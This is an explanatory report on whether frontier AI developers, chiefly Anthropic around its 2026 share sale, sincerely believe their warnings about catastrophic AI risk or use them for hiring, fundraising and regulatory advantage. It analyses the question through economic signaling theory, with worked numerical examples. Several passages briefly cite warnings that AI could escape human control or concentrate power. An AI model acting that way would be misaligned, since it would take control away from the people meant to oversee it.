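# How AI developers use concern about catastrophic risk in hiring, fundraising and competition, and how outsiders can judge their motives

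## The dispute and the terms it needs

Several frontier developers (firms that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability) have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. These firms also compete for a small pool of researchers, raise very large sums of money, and try to influence the laws that will bind them and their rivals. A reputation for taking catastrophic risk seriously can help with all three. People have therefore long disputed whether the companies mean what they say, and how outsiders could find out.

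The dispute intensified in November 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public. On November 18, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence open letter. The signatories accuse Anthropic of contradicting itself by warning that AI able to build better versions of itself could concentrate power and escape human control, while it "races to build it first". They also charge that the company uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

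The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the letter and gave details. As Constantin summarised them in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need at each level of danger, to drop the commitments to pause on its own. It also lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

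About 430 people had signed by the evening of the first trading day, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). They include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the head of the Authors Guild and a former prime minister of Nepal also signed. Some signatories have business interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes openly available models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded the rival developer xAI. These interests don't make them wrong, but a reader who gives less weight to Anthropic's words because they serve Anthropic should treat these signatories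 the same way.

Anthropic answers that it promotes a "race to the top". In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson says the company wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". *Two Anthropics* (Dubach) divides the company's founding argument into two claims. The first is that powerful AI is coming whether or not cautious laboratories work at the frontier, so they should be there. The second is that once one of them competes on safety, its rivals will have to follow.

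The second claim implies that safety must give Anthropic a competitive advantage, because rivals will copy a safety practice for competitive reasons only if it brings in customers, staff or goodwill. Critics treat a safety brand that attracts investors and employees as grounds for suspicion, but the company's plan depends on having such a brand. Both sides can therefore accept the same facts about the brand and still disagree about the motives of the people behind it. Several rivals have adopted safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, which may be evidence that the plan has worked, but Dubach observes that shared pressure from regulators could explain the resemblance just as well.

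### What the developers have said about the risk

The Center for AI Safety had organised a very different letter three years earlier. Published on May 30, 2023, it was a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of researchers. The letter committed nobody to anything and named no policy, deadline or company, which is probably why the heads of three competing firms could agree on it. By signing, they put on record that they regarded extinction as a possibility worth the world's attention.

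OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Earlier that year Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky quote the line in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They contrast it with Altman's appearance before Congress in 2023, where he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, but not extinction. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026) reported that in November 2026 he called the rivalry among developers a bad thing and said the moment called for more caution.

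Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though some added that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, played a part. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In its prospectus, the document a firm must publish before it sells shares, the company also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern it said exists even among its own staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever made by a company going public.

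Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Hassabis and two colleagues started DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. Hassabis has called the probability of catastrophe non-zero but declined to give a figure. He speaks of the danger less often than Amodei does. His laboratory can draw on Google's advertising profits, so it has had less need to win over outside investors.

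Safe Superintelligence is named for its concern with safety. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and another signatory of the 2023 sentence, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that a safe superintelligence would be the company's first and only product, and that this would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months. In July he announced his own laboratory, xAI. He has since put the chance that AI ends in disaster at 10% to 20%. His rocket company SpaceX now owns xAI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted.

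Meta is a useful comparison because Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, dismissed talk of extinction as nonsense. Meta still hired leading researchers and spent heavily on AI, so a frontier developer can get people and money without warning of extinction. Its tone has shifted somewhat. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

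A chief executive's words are also a poor guide to what the staff think. In July 2026, employees of several developers signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the signatory list, has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Because the companies differ in size and 267 of the signatories were anonymous, the counts can't be used to rank the firms by how worried their employees are, but they do show that some employees at all four are worried, including at Meta. Anthropic and Meta each consist of thousands of people who disagree, so what either company "believes" may depend on which of them make the decisions.

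### Belief, motive and conduct

People who argue about the developers' honesty tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the speaker believes the risk is real, why the speaker mentions it in that setting and to that audience, and whether the belief changes what the company does.

Altman's record in 2023 shows how the first two can differ. He may have held the same belief all year and still judged that it suited an open letter better than a Senate hearing. Its omission from the hearing is therefore much stronger evidence about his choice of words than about his beliefs.

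A company's beliefs and its conduct can differ just as easily. The newsletter essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* goes through Anthropic's revision of its safety policy and finds the reasoning sound. Its concern is that the commitment did not survive once it became a disadvantage, even though "no one had to lie." A company can also behave carefully without believing in catastrophic risk, because it fears lawsuits or because its customers insist.

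Anthropic's critics make different accusations. The MisAnthropic Statement attacks the company's motives for speaking and its conduct, but does not say that its leaders secretly think AI is harmless. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, told Constantin that the danger lay in "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", and people who have convinced themselves of something are sincere about it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. That is a judgement of its conduct, and would apply even if every employee were honest.

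Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, comes closer to denying that the company holds the belief. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle*, she describes a "veneer of safety" that the company used to market itself and is now dropping because it is no longer profitable. Her account may be right, but it attributes both the warnings and the retreat from them to self-interest. Because self-interest could explain either course of action, the one the company took gives her account little support.

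Answering the three questions would not settle whether AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are critical of the chief executives, insist on this in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*. The danger may be real or imaginary whether or not talking about it is profitable. They add that researchers with no corporate incentive gave the same warnings years before these companies existed. An outsider who caught every executive in a lie would learn how far to trust executives, but would still have to study the technology to judge the danger.

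In this report, sincere concern means believing that the risk is real, whether or not saying so brings any benefit. Instrumental use means stating the concern because it brings staff, money, customers or favourable rules. A developer can do both, just as a doctor can believe in a treatment and earn a living from it. A stated concern may be sincere or insincere, and useful to the speaker or not, which gives four cases.

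| | Stating the concern helps the company | Stating the concern brings no benefit, or does harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker believes the risk is real** | A founder fears AI and says so; researchers who share the fear come to work there. | An executive keeps warning although customers, officials or investors resent it. |
| **The speaker does not believe it** | An executive repeats the warnings because recruits and investors respond to them. | There is little reason to speak; at most an old slogan has outlived its purpose. |

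A critic who shows that a company benefits from its warnings about AI has not settled whether its leaders believe them, because a founder who is afraid and an executive who is pretending say the same things to the same people. Benefit and belief may even go together. Founders who fear AI tend to hire others who fear it and seek investors who do not mind, and after some years fear of AI is an asset in their company. An outsider can learn more from warnings that do not help the company, since someone who is pretending has little reason to give them.

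The table is a simplification. Belief comes in degrees, and someone who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% but says 20% in public is neither sincere nor a complete fraud. People can also come to believe claims they benefit from making.

### How concern could serve a company

Stating concern about catastrophic risk could help a developer attract staff and capital and gain a market or legal advantage over competitors.

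The simplest use of this concern is in hiring. Few people can do frontier research, and some of them think the work could end in disaster. An employer that shares their worry can offer them, besides a salary, a reason to believe that taking the job makes disaster less likely. The employer gains applicants it would otherwise not get, and may keep them when a rival offers higher pay. Anthropic's history fits this account. Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. The same concern can also turn employees against the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

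Concern about catastrophic risk could help a developer raise capital in two conflicting ways. Awe may lead investors to conclude that a technology powerful enough to end civilisation will also be lucrative. Reassurance may also attract them, since a careful company looks less likely to cause an accident, lose a lawsuit or frighten away corporate customers. Reassurance is easier to find than awe on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). There the company tells investors that it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose, and calls this structure consistent with its commitment to AI safety.

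The same filing gives less support to the claim that awe at AI's dangers attracts investors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read it closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company. If talk of danger sold shares, one would expect Anthropic's lawyers and bankers to have included more of it. Anthropic's commercial success also doesn't show by itself that the safety brand earned the money. Axios credited the company's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers.

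Concern about risk can bring a developer competitive and legal advantage partly through customers, who may prefer the supplier that seems safest, and partly through rules. A safety law that costs every developer the same fixed sum burdens the smallest most. A law against releasing powerful models for anyone to download would hurt firms that give such models away and help those that sell access. Economists use the term regulatory capture when rules come to serve the companies they regulate, for instance by keeping out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that the company's principles include "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". He also argued, more concretely, that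 Anthropic had backed California's safety bill SB 53 only after legislators exempted all but the largest developers, a point highlighted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would have had little reason to want that exemption.

A dispute over downloadable models in July 2026 shows how hard it is to infer a company's motives from its interests. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict such models. Google and OpenAI signed, and Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic's refusal looks self-interested because restrictions would protect its sales, but Google and OpenAI signed even though their AI businesses also depend mainly on selling access to closed models. They may have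 had other reasons to sign, such as keeping good relations with Nvidia or protecting downloadable models of their own. Anthropic could have declined because it feared what strangers might do with such models, because it feared losing revenue, or for both reasons.

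## Signaling theory and what makes stated concern believable

Anthropic's refusal to sign Huang's letter did not reveal why the company refused. Economists have studied this sort of problem since the 1970s, where one party knows something about itself that another wants to know, but the first has reasons to give a flattering answer. The second party can sometimes still learn the truth by looking at what the first is willing to give up.

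### Spence's job market

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who sees only an applicant's attributes and cannot tell how productive the applicant is until some time after hiring. He used "signals" only for attributes that applicants can change at some cost to themselves, such as education, and he counted time and mental strain as costs along with money. Every applicant would like to look productive, so education can tell applicants apart only if it costs the less productive ones more. In this report, "signal" has a looser meaning and covers anything observable that an outsider can use to infer what a company believes or intends.

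In his numerical example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive one is worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive worker *y* and the more productive one *y*/2. The employer guesses that anyone with at least a certain amount, *y*\*, is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and sets wages to match. Because the wage rises only at *y*\*, each worker chooses either no education or exactly *y*\*.

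The less productive worker does not study if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, so *y*\* must be greater than 1. The more productive worker studies if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, so *y*\* must be less than 2. With a threshold of 1.5, the less productive worker would be left with 0.5 after studying and does better with the wage of 1. The more productive worker is left with 1.25 after studying, and so studies. The employer's guess is then right about everyone, so the employer has no reason to change it.

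Economists say the signal separates the two groups, because only the more productive send it. If the threshold were 0.8, the less productive worker would study too, since 1.2 is more than 1. The groups would then pool, meaning that everyone would have the diploma and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Education in this example teaches workers nothing the employer can use. It is informative only because it burdens some workers more than others. The economist David Autor explains in his lecture notes on the model that people may have good private reasons to send a signal that has no value to society, or does harm. A developer could likewise spend heavily on a safety measure that makes nobody safer, and the spending might still reveal something about its leaders. The sender also doesn't have to intend a signal. Spence's applicants may think only of their wages, and a company that cancels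 a product because its engineers are frightened has sent a signal even if nobody there thought about appearances.

### The price of caution

The same reasoning applies to a company that says it is worried about catastrophic risk. Suppose a cautious act, such as delaying a product, costs any company 140 units of money. The leaders of a sincere company care about the caution itself and would pay 80 for it, so their net cost is 60. The leaders of an insincere company don't care about it, so their net cost is the full 140. Both kinds of company gain the same reputation for safety if they act cautiously, and that reputation brings in staff, customers and goodwill.

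| Value of the reputation | Sincere company's gain from caution | Insincere company's gain from caution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −10 | −90 | Neither is cautious |
| 100 | +40 | −40 | Only the sincere company is cautious |
| 150 | +90 | +10 | Both are cautious |

When the reputation is worth 100, only the sincere company acts cautiously, so an outsider who sees caution can conclude that the company is sincere. At 150, caution is profitable for the insincere company too, so the outsider can no longer use it to tell the two apart, even though it costs the same. Caution therefore becomes weaker evidence of sincerity as a reputation for safety becomes more valuable. A delay may be good evidence when a laboratory is small and has few customers, but poor evidence once corporate buyers choose suppliers by their safety record.

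This creates a problem for Anthropic's "race to the top". If the plan works, the public gets careful conduct from every developer, but outsiders can no longer tell from that conduct which developers are sincere. The difference would reappear if the reward shrank, because the insincere company would give up caution once the reputation was worth less than 140, while the sincere one would continue until it was worth less than 60. A company's conduct when money is short, or after the public has lost interest in safety, is therefore better evidence of its motives than its conduct while safety is popular.

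In the top row of the table, a sincere company may forgo caution because it can't afford it, so an outsider who sees no caution cannot conclude that the concern is fake.

Outsiders can also look for more expensive acts. Suppose the reputation is still worth 150 and an act costs 200. Sincere leaders would pay 80 for the caution itself, so their net cost is 120 and they gain 30, while the insincere company loses 50. In general, an act separates the two companies if it costs more than the reputation is worth, but less than the reputation and the caution are worth together to sincere leaders. Here that means a cost between 150 and 230. If sincere leaders would pay only 5 for the caution, the range shrinks to between 150 and 155, which makes mild sincerity very hard to demonstrate.

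The example assumes a fixed reward, which fits some audiences better than others. A bank that buys an AI system wants it not to leak customer records, and will pay for careful engineering whatever the engineers' motives. But a researcher who wants an employer that shares her fears needs the company to be sincere. If half of all companies are sincere and every company is cautious, caution no longer reassures her much, and a reputation worth 150 to a company when she was certain might now be worth 75. An insincere company would not spend 140 to gain 75. Some insincere companies would stop being cautious, and caution would become informative again. Spence's employer corrects mistaken beliefs in a similar way, by observing how new workers perform. Outsiders can seldom check a developer's sincerity afterwards, so this correction may be slow or never happen.

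### Words that cost nothing

Publishing a warning costs far less than delaying a product. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such statements can carry some information as long as the speaker's interests partly overlap with the listener's. In their model, a sender knows a quantity that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

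Suppose the danger of a new AI model lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. The developer knows the level, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The developer wants them 10 points stricter, because it expects strict rules to hurt its rivals more than itself. Each is worse off the further the rules are from what it wants.

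A developer can't credibly report an exact figure in this setting. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer that knew the danger was 40 would report 50. The regulator would expect this and subtract 10, the developer would add more, and the reports would soon carry no information. The developer can, however, credibly say "low" when the danger is under 30 and "high" when it is over 30. The regulator then sets the rules at the middle of the range reported, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A developer whose model has a danger of exactly 30 would like rules at 40, which is 25 points from either outcome, so it has no preference between the two words. A developer below 30 prefers the result of saying "low", and one above 30 prefers the result of saying "high", so neither has a reason to lie.

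Crawford and Sobel proved that in their model the sender always reveals only which interval the truth lies in. The closer the two parties' interests, the more the receiver can learn. In the example, if the developer wanted rules 25 or more points too strict, it would say "high" whatever it knew, so the regulator would ignore the message.

The direction of the bias matters as much as its size. If the developer wanted rules 10 points too *loose*, the boundary would move from 30 to 70, and "high" would mean a danger between 70 and 100. The same warning would then be much more alarming, because the developer had a reason not to give it. A single public statement can also reach audiences that give the developer different incentives. Talk of extinction may attract recruits and put off corporate customers, so it deserves more weight in a sales pitch than in a job advertisement.

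In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows what the sender wants. Outsiders often don't know what AI developers want. The dispute over whether Anthropic's warnings help or hurt its business is partly about whether the company has an incentive to overstate or understate risk. A listener who gets this wrong will misinterpret even an honest report that the risk is high.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, at one end of a range. At the other end, a speaker can stay silent but cannot lie. Many corporate statements fall in between, where lying is possible but penalized. A podcast interview is close to cheap talk, while a share prospectus is further along because securities law punishes false statements in it. But the law mainly deters companies from hiding dangers. Investors rarely sue over exaggerated ones, so a sentence about extinction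 in a list of risk factors may carry very little penalty for a company.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

Governments have to judge one another's threats and promises without a court to enforce them, and scholars of international relations have classified the costs of such signals. James Fearon described two kinds in 1997. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argued that there must be four, distinguished by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word.

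| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Paid later** | Installment costs | Tied hands |

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four to AI. A sender ties its hands by making a commitment it would suffer for breaking. CSET's examples include public commitments to test and evaluate AI models. A developer that promises to test every model before release loses credibility with its customers, staff and officials only if it breaks the promise.

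This mechanism works only if somebody notices the breach and cares about it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which teams that skip safety work move faster but risk a disaster that costs them their winnings. Teams may first pledge to work safely, and some pledge and then cut corners. Voluntary pledges led to good outcomes in every version of a short race studied, but in the model a rival or an outside institution can slow down any team that breaks its word. A published promise with no such penalty lacks the part that makes the pledges work. Spence's job applicants have little reputation to lose because they seldom return to the market, but frontier developers face the same officials, recruits and investors year after year, which at least gives those audiences repeated chances to punish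 a broken promise.

A sunk cost can't be recovered, whatever the sender does next. CSET's examples include large investments in facilities for testing AI. A developer that builds a testing laboratory has spent the money even if it later ignores the results. Outsiders should subtract the laboratory's value to the company's products from its cost, since a company that would have built it anyway has given up nothing to show concern.

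Installment costs are those the sender commits to bear in the future. A developer might agree to keep accounts of how it uses the AI chips in its data centres, which is one of the measures CSET lists. It would then bear the expense and the loss of secrecy every year. CSET also discusses the behaviour of OpenAI and Anthropic around the release of their chatbots in 2023 as a case of company signaling. The sender may later stop bearing installment costs, and Quek points out that the promise to bear them may itself need the support of something like tied hands.

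Reducible costs are payments made now that the sender can partly recover later by keeping its word. Quek's example is a government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters. The shelters cost money immediately, but they would make the war less painful to fight, so an adversary has more reason to believe the threat. CSET's AI example is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect. A developer that has paid for this research can recover some of the cost by selling models it has inspected closely, but it loses that return if it abandons inspection.

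Real signals usually involve several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. A developer that announces a large safety team ties its hands a little with the announcement, sinks some money into recruiting, and takes on salaries for years to come. An outsider can use Quek's classification to ask which of these costs the company could still escape.

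Quek also tested how people respond to the four kinds of signal. In December 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults about an imaginary country that threatens war over territory. The country's signal cost 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and respondents rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6.

| Type of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
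| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four types of cost, only reducible costs raised credibility when they were small. For the other three, a small cost was no more convincing than none, and Quek suggests that a half-hearted sacrifice may even reveal a lack of resolve. Installment costs had the weakest effect, perhaps because people discount future payments.

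The differences between the types call for caution because the wording of the question alone seems to have moved average ratings by more than a point, which is more than a high cost did for any type except reducible costs. In the no-cost column, all four signals are equally free, yet their average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. The experiments also measured what people believe about a threat, not whether they are right to believe it or how they would judge a company that says it is careful.

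### Why reassurance is difficult

A developer that speaks about catastrophic risk is usually trying to reassure listeners that it will handle a dangerous technology responsibly. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, compares such signals with threats between states and argues that reassurance is harder. A government that really means to fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on a public threat, because it never intends to back down. But the well-known signals of peaceful intent, such as cutting an army or accepting an arms treaty that favours the other side, usually hurt even an honest sender. A peaceful country that disarms becomes more exposed to its other neighbours.

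Honest senders may hold back, or send only weak signals that dishonest ones can easily copy. A sincere developer considering a pause faces a similar problem. Pausing would reduce its revenue and might also cede influence to a rival it considers reckless, which it would see as a loss for safety as well as profit. Its refusal to pause is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems, although an insincere developer could give the same justification.

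Yoder adds that rising powers have a particular reason to behave well while they are weak, since good behaviour keeps others from opposing them. Their conduct may change once they no longer need anyone's approval. Patell and Guest (2026) apply this worry to advanced AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. A government that planned to exploit such a lead would gain more from being trusted in the meantime than a restrained government would, so it would willingly accept any sunk or installment cost that the restrained government accepted.

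This objection concerns the benefits of signaling, whereas Spence's condition concerns its costs. In the numerical example, both companies valued a safety reputation equally. Suppose instead that the insincere company expects to dominate the industry if nobody interferes, and that being trusted is worth 160 to it but only 50 to the sincere one. Caution now yields 160 − 140 = 20 for the insincere company and 50 − 60 = −10 for the sincere one. Only the insincere company is cautious, so an outsider who took caution as proof of sincerity would trust the wrong company. Few real cases are likely to be so extreme, but the higher the stakes a company sees in winning the race to advanced AI, the less an outsider can conclude from what it spends on caution.

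Patell and Guest also note that signals reveal the intentions of those who hold power today, and that both the people and their intentions can change. An honest signal may therefore be out of date five years later. The problem applies to companies with little adjustment. Chief executives leave, boards turn over, new shareholders arrive, and leaders who profit from a belief may talk themselves into it.

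One remedy they consider is escrow, a reducible cost in which a government hands over assets and gets them back only if it keeps its promise. Escrow gives the government a reason to keep its word whatever its motives, so nobody has to guess at them. They warn that the deposit might have to be enormous to outweigh what a government could gain by breaking its promise. Companies have an advantage over states here because courts can enforce their contracts. A developer could in principle sign an agreement to forfeit a large sum if it released a model without the tests it had promised. Even a sincere company might hesitate to sign, since it can't foresee which tests will make sense in three years, but such a contract would be far more informative than another statement of principles.

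### Signals that lose their meaning

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies signaling theory to AI companies. She uses "beneficence signaling" to mean all the ways developers can express to users, regulators, the public and one another that their technology and their way of building it are good for society. These include press releases, ethical principles and everything else outsiders can see, even what a company leaves unsaid, so a company cannot choose which of its actions others will read as signals.

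Two companies may publish the same ethical commitments, one because it means them and the other to please customers and regulators. Rosenstock argues that outsiders cannot tell them apart, because intentions "are not the sorts of things that can be detected." She recommends looking at how easily a company could fake a signal, which she treats as a matter of degree. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle can't do the same. Poisonous frogs advertise their poison with bright colours, but harmless frogs can be brightly coloured too, and the more of them there are, the less reliable the colours are as a warning.

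In her account, a signal's cost and the difficulty of faking it have much the same effect, since either can keep insincere people from sending it. Difficulty of faking is sometimes easier to apply to a company. For example, the cost of letting independent auditors examine a model is hard to estimate, but one can ask whether a developer with something to hide could allow the audit and still look good. The answer depends on what the auditors see and who decides what they publish.

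Her framework also separates the honesty of the people who write a statement from what the statement reveals about their company. The staff who draft a set of principles may mean every word, but if nothing inside the company makes its later decisions follow those principles, the document shows only what the staff intended and doesn't help predict what the company will do.

Signals also change meaning once people begin to reward them. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Her example is a colonial policy that paid a bounty for dead cobras and led people to breed them, so a dead cobra no longer meant one fewer snake in the wild. A published safety framework could likewise stop being a reliable sign of concern. When few developers had one, writing it took some thought and probably reflected some concern. If investors and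 officials expect every developer to have one, companies will produce frameworks whether or not they are concerned.

The shift may be too gradual to notice. Rosenstock observes that a shopkeeper who sells two kilograms of rice as five will soon be caught, but one who sells by a vague unit such as a "bushel" can shrink it a little at a time. Developers can gradually change what they mean by words such as "responsible" and "safe" in the same way. It is much harder to reinterpret a promise to stop training if a model reaches a specified result on a specified test, and a company that wants to retreat from such a promise has to change the text publicly. Companies can also mislead with true statements, for example by publishing only the safety tests on which a model did well. Developers know far more about their systems than anyone else does, so outsiders may take a long time to learn what the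 developers already know.

Rosenstock's claim that intentions are undetectable is right if detecting them means being certain of them. Employers can't be certain how productive an applicant will be either, but they still learn something from a diploma. Similarly, an outsider can ask how much a given signal should change the odds that a developer's stated concern is sincere.

### Putting signals together

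Outsiders can weigh evidence of a company's sincerity using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the company is sincere divided by its probability if it is not. They start with some odds that the company is sincere and multiply them by the ratio to get new odds. For example, if the starting odds are even (1 to 1) and the ratio is 3, the new odds are 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

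Suppose 95% of sincere companies would publish a safety pledge and 85% of insincere ones would too. The ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. Now suppose half of sincere companies would give up a large contract over a safety concern, but only 10% of insincere ones would. That ratio is 5. If refusing the contract also wins the company new customers, more insincere companies would refuse, say 35%, and the ratio falls to about 1.43.

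| Observation | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sincerity, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a pledge | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Gives up a large contract | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.00 | 83% |
| Gives up a contract and wins new customers by it | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.43 | 59% |

The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has lists of sincere and insincere developers from which to count how often each kind gives up a contract. Sincerity also comes in degrees, which two columns of probabilities don't capture. The exercise is still useful because it makes people who disagree about a company say where they disagree. A critic who thinks the lost contract was good advertising would put the probability at 0.35 where an admirer would put it at 0.10, and both could look for evidence of how customers responded.

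The absence of a signal is also evidence. On the same numbers, 5% of sincere companies and 15% of insincere ones would publish no pledge, so the likelihood ratio for silence is one third, which lowers the probability that a company is sincere from 50% to 25%. When nearly every company makes a pledge, refusing to make it is much stronger evidence of insincerity than making it is of sincerity. Keeping large contracts is weaker evidence of insincerity than silence, because half of sincere companies would keep them too, compared with 90% of insincere ones. That ratio of 0.5/0.9 lowers the probability of sincerity from 50% to 36%.

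People who agree on the strength of the evidence can also still disagree about the company because they started with different views. Someone who first put the chance that the company is sincere at 10% would raise it to 36% after the costly refusal in the second row, and would still think the company probably insincere. Someone who started at 90% would move to 98%.

If two signals are independent, their ratios multiply. A pledge and a lost contract would together have a ratio of 1.12 × 5, or about 5.6, which gives a probability of 85%. Two signals are independent if, among sincere companies, those that send one are no more likely than the others to send the second, and the same holds among insincere companies. Signals from the same company rarely meet this condition. The same few executives approve them, the same communications staff prepare them, and one decision to build a safety brand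 can produce a pledge, a research grant, a conference and a series of interviews.

Treating related signals as independent can cause a large error. Ten pledges, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.12, would raise even odds of sincerity to about 3 to 1, or 75%. If all ten followed from one decision to look careful, the last nine add nothing, and the probability should still be 53%. Outsiders can avoid this error by estimating how likely each new signal was *given the earlier ones*, first for a sincere company and then for an insincere one. A company of either kind that has published nine pledges will probably publish a tenth. Evidence overlaps less when different people produced it for different purposes, as with a lost contract, an engineer's resignation letter and a memo that its author never expected outsiders to read.

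## Experiments on moral missions, self-persuasion and risk warnings

What outsiders can learn about a company from its caution depends partly on how much a reputation for safety is worth to the company. Nobody has measured that value for an AI developer, but economists have measured what a good cause is worth to more ordinary employers. Other experiments offer evidence on whether people come to believe what they argue and how talk of extinction affects an audience.

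### What a good cause is worth to an employer

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, recruited people for small online jobs and told some of them, chosen at random, that the employer was socially responsible. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short, low-paid tasks, 434 Americans named the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute job. A random draw then set the payment, and only workers who had said they would accept that amount got the job. Workers who overstated their minimum therefore risked losing a job they were willing to do.

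Workers who had read a message about the employer's charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the others asked for 15.8. This difference of about 12% was significant only at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence by itself. Most of it came from workers with perfect approval ratings. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than everyone else, and with it that premium was about 6 cents smaller.

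Burbano's second experiment used a real start-up that was hiring for data entry on the freelancing site Elance. Some of the 79 applicants read that the company wanted to have "a positive impact on the broader community and on the environment". These applicants bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for the rest. A few very high bids widened the gap, which was about $30 after excluding extreme bids and adjusting for some differences between applicants. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, which may have affected the bids too.

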